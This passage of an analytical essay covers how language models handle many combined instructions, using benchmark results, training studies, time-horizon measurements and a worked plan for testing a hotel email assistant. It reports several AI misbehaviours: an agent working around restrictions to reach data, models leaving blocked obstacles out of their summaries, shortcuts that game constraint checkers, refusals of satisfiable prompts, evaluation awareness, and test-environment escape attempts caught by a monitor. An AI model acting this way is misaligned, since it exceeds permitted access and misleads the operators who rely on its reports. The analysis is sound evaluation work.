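| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 | 90% or more |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 16.9% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 1 | 67% |

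GPT-5.5 did best by a wide margin, but it still fell below 50% at seven constraints. Twelve of the fifteen models fell below 50% at three or fewer.

Some of the low scores have little to do with combining constraints. The prompts required models to put the final answer between two tags, and the checking programs checked only the text inside. If the tags were missing, they checked the whole response, including any working notes, so a note such as "I must avoid the letter j" would break the rule it describes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often left out the tags. Omitting them is a failure to follow an instruction, as Vasileva points out, but it can also make a response fail most of its constraints at once, however well the model had handled them.

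Limits on output length also affected the ranking. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), but Claude Opus 4.7 was allowed 16,384 because it needed room to reason. It had ranked tenth with the smaller limit and rose to second with the larger one. Other models that reason at length might have improved too, so the ranking is not a fair comparison of their abilities. Developers have released newer models since these tests, so a limit of six or seven constraints may no longer reflect the state of the art.

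### Testing the product rule on these results

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, which would make the joint pass rate roughly the product of the individual rates. The published averages don't fit this. If eight constraints each had an independent 40.7% pass rate, all eight would pass together less than 0.1% of the time (0.407⁸), but the actual joint rate was 5.7%.

Much of the discrepancy arises because the averages combine very different models. If one model satisfies each constraint 80% of the time and another never satisfies any, their average is 40%, and 0.4⁸ is about 0.07%. But the better model satisfies all eight constraints about 17% of the time (0.8⁸), so their average rate of satisfying all eight is about 8%, more than a hundred times higher. A sensible estimate therefore requires multiplying the rates within each model before averaging across models. Doing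 this with the eight-constraint rates for Vasileva's fifteen models gives about 1.5%, nearly all of it from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The observed 5.7% is still almost four times as high, so failures must also cluster within individual models. The two best models both show this clustering. On prompts with five constraints, Claude Opus 4.7 satisfied 80.2% of individual constraints. Independent failures would give a joint pass rate of 33% (0.802⁵), but its actual joint rate did not fall below 50% until prompts had six constraints. On prompts with six, GPT-5.5 satisfied 85.8% of individual constraints, which would give 40%, but its joint rate was still at least 50%.

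Vasileva's evidence for independence is a low average correlation between failures. For each pair of constraints, the coefficient φ measures whether a response that fails one tends to fail the other. It is 1 if they always fail together and 0 if their failures are unrelated. The average was 0.067. Even a correlation this small matters across eight constraints, because they form 28 pairs. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model in which all pairs are equally correlated, it raises the estimate from 1.5% to about 2.7%.

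The average probably also understates the clustering in some models, because Vasileva used the median across models for each pair, and a few models with strongly linked failures barely affect a median. Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably one of these models, since it tended to satisfy every constraint when it used the tags and to fail many at once when it didn't. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on possible prompts were refusals, which presumably break most constraints together.

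The highest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, φ was 0.50 between asking for an exact number of sentences and asking for sentences whose initials spell a word, because a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both. Vasileva argues convincingly that this link is mechanical and not a sign that one constraint distracts the model from the other. The data are less informative about particular pairs, because there were only about 500 prompts with six constraints and any given pair would have appeared together in about a dozen.

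On this test, the product rule correctly predicts that joint success falls much faster than individual success, but it overestimates how fast.

The term "phase transition", which Vasileva uses for the decline, fits less well. In physics and in the study of logic puzzles, it usually means an abrupt change at a critical point, as when water freezes. Vasileva's own formula for the average joint pass rate is

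*e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.003,

a smooth curve on which each added constraint removes roughly 31% of the remaining success. Nothing special happens at five, six or seven constraints. The point at which a model drops below 50% is useful for comparing models, but it moves if one chooses 40% or 90% instead. Vasileva also explains that the decline needs no interaction between constraints, unlike the transitions in logic puzzles from which the term comes. The smoothness is partly a result of averaging, and a single model's curve could be steeper.

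### The constraints that suffer most

As constraints were added, models' compliance with those on the overall shape of a text fell twice as fast as their compliance with those on particular words or letters. Models always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but did so only 40% of the time on average across all prompts. They avoided a particular word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 90% overall. The steepest individual decline was for never using the same word twice, from 47% alone to 28% overall.

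Vasileva's explanation is that some constraints require attention throughout a response, while others require a single decision. Each checking program also gave partial credit, so a response of 48 words instead of 50 scored 0.96 out of 1. Compliance tended to decline faster on constraints where partial credit was much higher than the pass rate. The rank correlation between this gap and the slope of the decline was −0.584. On "use no word twice", models averaged 78.6% partial credit but passed only 28.4% of the time.

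Vasileva takes such a gap to mean that the model understood the constraint but could not keep following it. That is plausible for counting words. But the gap also depends on how much partial credit each program gives, and an ordinary paragraph would earn a fair score for unique words without any effort to avoid repetition. A ban on one letter fits the theory poorly. Its 49-point gap implies that it should be hard to maintain, yet models did about as well on it in long lists of constraints as when it was the only one.

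### What helped and what did not

Vasileva tested whether planning first helps models follow more constraints, as it should if they fail because they lose track of a long list. She asked three models to write a plan before answering and compared them with the same models given the same output limit but no request for a plan. Planning made no consistent difference, and GPT-5.5 fell below 50% at seven constraints with planning and eight without. Raising the output limit without asking for a plan did help DeepSeek V4 Pro, which fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three.

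Asking models to check and revise their answers raised DeepSeek's joint pass rate by 11.5 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 3.7, but did not improve Claude Opus 4.7's. Giving a model five attempts, and counting a success if any of them met every constraint, moved the 50% point by one or two constraints. If attempts were independent, a model with a 30% chance on each would succeed at least once in five about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The actual improvement was only about two fifths of what independence predicts. Models wrote different responses each time but tended to fail on the same prompts. This would also help explain why joint pass rates are higher than the product rule predicts, since models would meet the constraints together on easy prompts and miss them together on hard ones.

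Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about prompting in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, and they dispute that constraints are independent. They had a model produce eleven answers to an instruction and estimated whether satisfying one constraint made satisfying another less likely. When two constraints seemed to conflict or be unrelated, the model wrote an extra instruction linking them. For example, if the answer must be both comprehensive and under 200 words, the extra instruction might suggest bullet points for the key details. The method reduced violations by 39% compared with ordinary prompting.

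The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Vasileva's generator discarded incompatible combinations, and its checking programs could not test for vague qualities like "comprehensive". Zhao and colleagues included such constraints, which can make a word limit harder to meet without strictly contradicting it. Their interference estimates are noisy because each rests on only eleven answers, but the improvement doesn't depend on the estimates being accurate. Extra instructions may help simply by giving the model a concrete way to meet two demands, which a general request for a plan does not.

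### Impossible instructions

Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts with contradictory constraints to see which constraint a model would violate. The checking programs never passed a response on every constraint, which is reassuring because any such pass would have been an error.

When a prompt banned a letter but required words containing it, models included the words in 73% to 100% of cases and obeyed the ban in at most 7%. When one constraint required digits and another forbade them, they obeyed the ban in 84% to 91% of cases. These preferences stayed the same when Vasileva hid a contradiction among several compatible constraints.

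When two constraints conflict, models can favour the one they break more often in long lists. One prompt banned the letter "r" and also set an ordering puzzle about a rabbit, a raccoon, a raven and other animals with an "r" in their names. Models satisfied the puzzle 33% of the time and the ban only 7%, although compliance normally falls more for ordering puzzles than for letter bans as constraints are added. Vasileva suggests that models keep the constraint that took more work, but warns that the result is based on only three prompts.

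Users would often prefer to be told when an instruction is impossible, but the refusals by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro show that models do not reliably judge this either. GPT-5.5 refused less often, in 17% of its failures on prompts that could be satisfied.

### Training on some constraints and testing on others

If per-constraint reliability limits joint success, developers can try to raise it by training. Constraints suit reinforcement learning because a program can check whether the model met them and supply the reward. Such training generalises if the model also improves on constraints it was not rewarded for.

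*VerIF* (2025) reports that training on five broad types of constraint (length, keywords, format, content and style) improved results on most of the types in IFEval, including some that training had not covered. The improvement was larger for the types that training had covered.

Four more experiments used separate tests to measure the effect of training. Pyatkin and colleagues trained on IFEval's 25 constraint types and 29 of their own, then tested on IFBench. Zhang and colleagues assembled 16,000 prompts from several sources. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, used 48 constraint types, starting with one constraint per prompt and working up to five. Mehta and colleagues used about 900 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each, written by experts.

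| Study | Model | Test not used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyatkin and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B | IFBench | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | IFBench | 29.9% | 40.5% |
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | AgentIF, instructions for agents | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | AdvancedIF, expert-written criteria | 28.2% | 36.6% |

All four found some transfer, though the amounts vary and all the models are small. Ren and colleagues found that gains were usually larger on tests resembling the training data. Their smallest model improved by 21.6 points on IFEval but by only 1.3 on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. Mehta and colleagues, who work for the data company Surge AI, report that their model's score for remembering earlier instructions on the same test rose from 23.6% to 45.7%, even though every training prompt was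 a single message. They suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or over several messages. The result comes from one training run, and they have not tested this explanation.

Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on a wider variety of constraints improved scores on unseen ones, which resembles Moisio and colleagues' finding on SCAN and COGS that variety in training mattered more than quantity. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training with fewer, even though the test prompts had at most two or three. Models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did worse than models trained and tested on the same range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as an exact match, and often better. Leaving all length constraints out of training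 lowered the IFEval score considerably, while leaving out constraints on capital letters hardly changed it.

A weak model seldom satisfies every constraint in a long list, so rewarding only complete success gives it little to learn from. Zhang and colleagues address this by changing the instruction after the model responds. If a response meets three of five constraints, they delete the other two from the prompt and treat the response as a success for the shorter instruction. This method produced the 40.5% on IFBench in the table, compared with 36.9% for rewarding the share of constraints satisfied and 34.1% for rewarding only complete success. Fu and Liu's partial credit had similarly helped Llama on SCAN's length split.

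Training models to follow constraints can also make their responses worse. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, the models trained by Pyatkin and colleagues tended to obey the constraint at the expense of the recipe. The Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures general response quality, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%, although its results in school mathematics barely changed. Pyatkin and colleagues recommend adding a reward for overall quality.

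### Satisfying a constraint without doing the task

A constraint only approximates what the user wants, and models sometimes satisfy it through shortcuts. One of Vasileva's constraints asked for an exact number of code blocks, and in 82.4% of the passing responses the blocks were empty. Another asked for sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted and recounted its sentences but missed by one word, while Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order. The checking programs had no rule against either shortcut.

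Constraints that a language model writes can be easy in a different way. To make long lists with little effort, researchers often ask a model to extract constraints from an existing article, which guarantees that at least one text satisfies them all. Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *UNSPECIFIC*, noticed that these constraints often copy details from the article. A model being tested can then copy the same details into its answer. For example, one constraint was to begin with high-school students walking out of class across Alaska, which a model can satisfy by doing little more than repeating it.

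Sharma and colleagues instead asked for constraints that two similar articles both satisfy, such as opening with students at a protest. They also replaced any constraint that a model had met without seeing it. With 39 constraints per prompt, GPT-5 Mini met 89.7% of the constraints from a single article and 78.2% of the new ones. Llama 3 8B met 50.7% and 38.1%, respectively.

Copying does not explain the whole drop. The more general constraints were easier at first, and GPT-5 Mini satisfied 95.1% of them. Over half were so vague that a model met them by accident, and scores fell only after Sharma and colleagues replaced those with harder ones. Constraints met by accident test nothing, and copied details test only whether a model can repeat text, so both inflate scores.

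Sharma and colleagues also shortened each response to a quarter of its length and checked the constraints again. GPT-5 Mini's rate on the original constraints dropped from 89.7% to 48.4%. They take this as a sign that the model had met many of them only superficially, for instance by adding a line to announce a happy ending. The test is too harsh for constraints that concern a detail, since a good summary leaves details out. It is more convincing as a way to compare the revised constraints drawn from one article with those drawn from two. GPT-5 Mini satisfied about 78% of both in the full text, but after summarising the rate was 35.5% for constraints from one article and 46.5% for those from two.

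## What the evidence supports about a deployed system

Someone who had read only the early SCAN papers might conclude that no deployed model deserves trust with a combination of instructions that nobody has tried on it. Written out in full, the argument would be:

1. Neural networks failed the harder SCAN splits, which required new combinations of familiar parts.
2. A deployed language model is the same kind of system as those networks.
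3. A new combination of instructions is new to the model in the way that "jump twice" was new to them.
4. The model's training covered its instructions no better than SCAN's training set covered "jump".
5. A failure matters in deployment for the same reasons that it counted as a failure on SCAN.
6. So the model will probably fail on new combinations, and nobody should rely on it for them.

The first premise is secure, but the next four are much weaker.

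### Problems with the argument from SCAN

Knowing that a deployed system is a neural network, or even a large pretrained one, tells us very little about how it will do. Deployed models are loosely the same kind of system as T5 and BART, since all of them are neural networks that read and write sequences, yet T5 did well on the add-jump split and BART failed it almost completely. Even a single model can fail or succeed depending on the prompt, as code-davinci-002 did on the length split.

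Requests to a deployed system are also usually novel in a different way. In the add-jump split, "jump" appeared in training only by itself, but when a deployed model is asked for a polite refusal in Portuguese in under 80 words, its training data presumably included refusals, Portuguese and word limits in many other requests. That is more like SCAN's random split, which the networks of 2017 could already handle.

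A company might, however, define an "amber booking" in one line of its system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) and expect the model to combine the term with every other rule. The term is almost as isolated as "jump" was in SCAN, although a definition in words is more help than SCAN gave. A prompt with fifteen rules may resemble SCAN's length split if most of the model's training examples had three or four.

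Training coverage is harder to judge because developers rarely disclose their data. Patel and colleagues' experiments with extra verbs suggest that a model will follow an instruction better when its training data contains many similar ones than when it contains few. An operator can guess that word limits are common in the data and amber bookings are not, but can't count either. Predicting failures from a model's internal representations might partly make up for this, but few operators can access those representations.

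Exact-match scoring counts every SCAN error equally, but some mistakes in deployment do much more harm than others. Someone who asked for three paragraphs and got four can delete one. An agent that performs 18 correct actions and then deletes the wrong folder may have done more harm than one that did nothing. An operator can't predict from SCAN scores which kind of mistake to expect.

The argument fails as it stands, but a narrower conclusion holds. Success on one set of combinations is weak evidence of success on a set chosen differently, as Sun and colleagues showed by comparing compositional tests. An operator therefore needs results on combinations like the ones the system will face.

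### From long tasks to reliability

People also make the opposite inference. AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor, now finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so people conclude that such a system must be able to handle a new pair of instructions.

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Its main measure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which that chance is one half. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with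 checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

Long tasks must involve many combinations of operations that were not in the model's training data, so a long horizon is evidence of compositional ability. It is much weaker evidence of reliability, because a model fails about half the tasks at its 50% horizon.

How far the tasks must shrink before failures become rare depends on the steepness of the curve. METR uses a logistic curve, which we can write as

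*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. Take *h* = 27 hours and, purely for illustration, β = 1. The model then has an 80% chance on tasks of 6.75 hours (*h*/4), a 90% chance on tasks of three hours (*h*/9), and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes (*h*/99).

The 16 minutes is at best a rough estimate. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% ones, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve is also doubtful in that range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Giving a model shorter tasks within that range might therefore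 not make it much more reliable.

A model with a 50% horizon may always succeed on some tasks of that length and always fail on others. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This breakdown is more useful to an operator than the average, because a specific job may be one the model always gets right. Only tests on that job, or on very similar ones, can establish this.

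The exact horizons are also less certain than the trend. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or longer, and had estimated the rest. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

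A bigger problem for operators is that METR's tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. They are self-contained, they state what counts as success, and a program can mark most of them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. The November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

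Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Critics have replied that the benchmark index behind the extrapolation may be a poor measure, and that some of the tasks employees assigned may have been impossible. These objections are fair, but to close the gap they would have to account for a factor of at least 33.

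Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar problem with comparisons between models. Hong tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower on the real tasks. An operator who chose between them by the index alone would have missed that difference.

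### Planning a test for one deployment

Suppose a hotel chain uses a model to answer guests' emails, with a system prompt containing 36 instructions. They include replying in the guest's language, staying under 150 words, quoting the booking number, never offering more than £50 in compensation, and passing any report of an injury to the duty manager. Only a few of the instructions apply to most emails, and which ones apply depends on what the guest writes.

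The 36 instructions form 630 pairs (36 × 35 / 2), 7,140 triples, and 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, combinations of all sizes. The chain can test every pair and perhaps every triple, but it will never test more than a tiny fraction of the larger combinations.

Before testing anything, the chain should check the list for combinations that no reply could satisfy. If a guest asks for the full cancellation terms and they run to 400 words, a reply of under 150 words can't include them all. Vasileva's experiments with impossible prompts showed that models often respond to such conflicts by breaking one of the rules without saying so. The chain can avoid this by deciding which rule takes priority and stating that in the prompt.

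The developers should also not see some combinations while they write and adjust the prompt. They will keep changing it until it handles their trial emails correctly, so success on those emails then shows little about any others. Setting aside a random fifth of the pairs (126) is easy, but SCAN's history suggests that random held-out items are the least demanding kind. The chain could also pick three instructions and, while adjusting the prompt, test each of them only in emails where no other instruction applies. That withholds 102 pairs and is closer to the add-jump split. Testing on emails that trigger more instructions than any the developers have worked with would correspond to the length split.

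An email that involves six rules tests 15 pairs at once, so covering all 630 pairs takes at least 42 emails (630 / 15). The true minimum is slightly higher, because 36 rules can't be arranged in groups of six so that each pair occurs exactly once. A simple program that repeatedly picks the group with the most uncovered pairs will produce a workable list. Each six-rule email also covers 20 triples, so covering all the triples would take at least 357 emails.

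Tests that cover every pair of instructions will catch a failure that two instructions cause together, but they can miss one that needs three. In SCAN's length split, for example, the training commands include every pair of "jump", "around" and "thrice" but never all three together, and most networks failed on "jump around left thrice". If the hotel chain can't test every triple, it should at least test those in which a mistake would be serious, such as the combination of an injury, a compensation claim and a reply in a language that the duty manager can't read.

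A reply should pass only if it follows every rule that applied to the email, because getting the booking number right does not make up for giving a guest an unauthorised £200. The results for individual rules are still worth keeping, because they show where to look when a reply fails. Someone should also check whether the reply answered the guest's question.

The output of most deployed models is partly random, so the same email may get a good reply on one run and a bad one on the next. Running each email several times reveals this variation. Rewording shows whether success depends on the phrasing that the developers happened to use. They should vary the guests' emails, the order of the rules and the wording of the rules.

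Differences in wording that seem trivial can matter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". Anthropic had used a description like the second in security tests where a setup mistake left the internet available. It thinks the false description may have led the model to question whether the systems it reached were real.

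### How many tests are enough

If a system fails on a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system passes all 300 tests, the exact upper bound on its failure rate is 0.99%. With one failure among the 300, the bound would rise to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

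If the hotel chain receives 10,000 emails a day, a 1% bound on the rate of bad replies still allows up to about 100 bad replies a day.

The calculation also assumes the tests are independent draws from the emails the system will face. Running 30 emails ten times each gives 300 results, but if a model always passes or always fails a given email, the chain has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound is 9.5%. Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and METR's figures for GPT-5 give a rough idea of where. If we assume the agent succeeded half the time on the middle third of tasks, the correlation between two runs of the same task is about 0.67. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.67, or about 7. The 300 results are then worth about 43 independent tests, which bound the failure rate at about 7%.

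A bound on the overall failure rate also doesn't apply to each pair of instructions. Suppose just one of the 630 pairs always fails, and the chain runs 300 tests, each with one pair chosen at random. The tests have a 62% chance of missing the faulty pair ((629/630)³⁰⁰). Testing every pair once would find it. If the pair fails only a tenth of the time, a single test will probably miss it, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Doing that for all 630 pairs takes 18,270 runs, which is practical for short emails but perhaps not for an agent that works for hours.

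It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of test. A random sample of real emails estimates how often guests will get a bad reply, while systematic coverage can find faults in combinations too rare to show up in the sample.

Neither provides much evidence about how the system will handle emails unlike those in the test. A sample from July may contain no complaints about heating, and a new loyalty scheme will bring requests that no earlier guest could have made. Changing the model also invalidates the result, even if the prompt stays the same.

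Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, but if a model does behave better when it suspects a test, even a random sample will understate the failure rate. The problem is probably smaller for questions about late check-out than for scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Using real past emails in the tests and continuing to mark a sample of replies after launch reduce it further.

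### Failures to combine and other failures

When the model replies badly to an email that involves two rules, it may have failed to combine them, or it may be unable to follow one of them at all. To find out which, the chain also has to test each rule alone.

Suppose the model follows rule A in 90% of replies when only A applies, and likewise for rule B. If neither rule affects how well it follows the other, it will follow both in at least 80% of replies, because the failures can cover at most 20%. A joint pass rate below 80% therefore means that at least one rule is harder to follow when the other also applies. If the model follows A only half the time even by itself, we can't infer anything about combination from a joint rate of 45%.

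Running each pair only ten times will produce false alarms. A pair whose true joint rate is 80% will score five or lower about 3.3% of the time. If all 630 pairs had that rate, about 21 would look alarming by chance. Developers should retest the suspicious pairs on new emails before they rewrite the prompt.

Some failures are unrelated to interpreting the instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, for example by working around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic judged their impact minimal. In most cases, Claude could not finish the task as given and found a way past the obstacle instead of stopping.

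The model had, in effect, been given two instructions, to finish the task and to stay within the limits. It could no longer satisfy both, and it followed the first. A system that composed instructions perfectly could do the same, because understanding both instructions doesn't settle which should take priority. These incidents are therefore poor evidence that Claude can't combine instructions, and passing a SCAN-like test wouldn't give us much reason to expect it to respect a limit.

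An operator can separate the two possibilities by testing the same restriction on one task the model can complete and one it can't. If the model breaks the restriction only on the task it can't complete, it can evidently follow both instructions together, and the problem is what it does when blocked. If it breaks the restriction on both tasks, it may not have processed the restriction at all. The operator should run this test only in a closed environment where the workaround can do no harm. According to PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum that summarised the report, Anthropic thinks clearer statements of the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures.

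*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so the models were evidently able to report the obstacles. An operator who judges a run by the agent's summary would count some of these failures as successes. It is safer to inspect the files, records or messages that the agent was supposed to produce.

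### Safeguards for untested combinations

Checking the output has a great advantage over testing in advance, because nobody has to anticipate which rules will combine. A program that checks for any offer above £50 works equally well whichever of the other 35 rules apply, and the hotel chain can run it on every reply.

Some rules can be enforced without relying on the model to obey them. If the payment system blocks any compensation above £50, a model that misreads the rule can still write a misleading email, but it can't send the money. Operators can often enforce the most important limits this way, by withholding a permission instead of adding another instruction.

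When only another model can check the replies, that model will make mistakes too. Suppose 2% of 10,000 replies are bad, and the checker catches 90% of the bad ones but also flags 5% of the good ones. It catches 180 of the 200 bad replies and lets 20 through, which cuts the failure rate from 2% to 0.2%. It also flags 490 good replies, so only 27% of the flagged replies are bad. These figures assume that the checker still catches 90% of bad replies for unusual combinations, and it may not. A checker built on a similar model could easily miss the same conflict between rules that the first model missed.

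Vasileva found that models tend to fail repeatedly on the same prompts, so asking the model to try again is a limited remedy. If the second reply also fails its check, it should probably go to a person.

Human reviewers can miss problems too, especially when most warnings are false alarms. Anthropic reports that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors, so flawed training environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Staff who have to check 670 flagged emails to find 180 bad ones could easily do the same, although they would be judging emails rather than training environments.

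Human approval is most useful where actions are few, consequential and hard to reverse, such as cancelling a group booking or deleting a guest's records. The approver needs to see the action and the rules that apply to it, since the agent's summary may leave out an important obstacle. Approval also has to come before the action. Anthropic's monitor for its test environments also intervenes beforehand. When it flags an attempt to escape, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company added the monitor after incidents in which the test environment's configuration, the single layer of protection it had largely relied on, failed.
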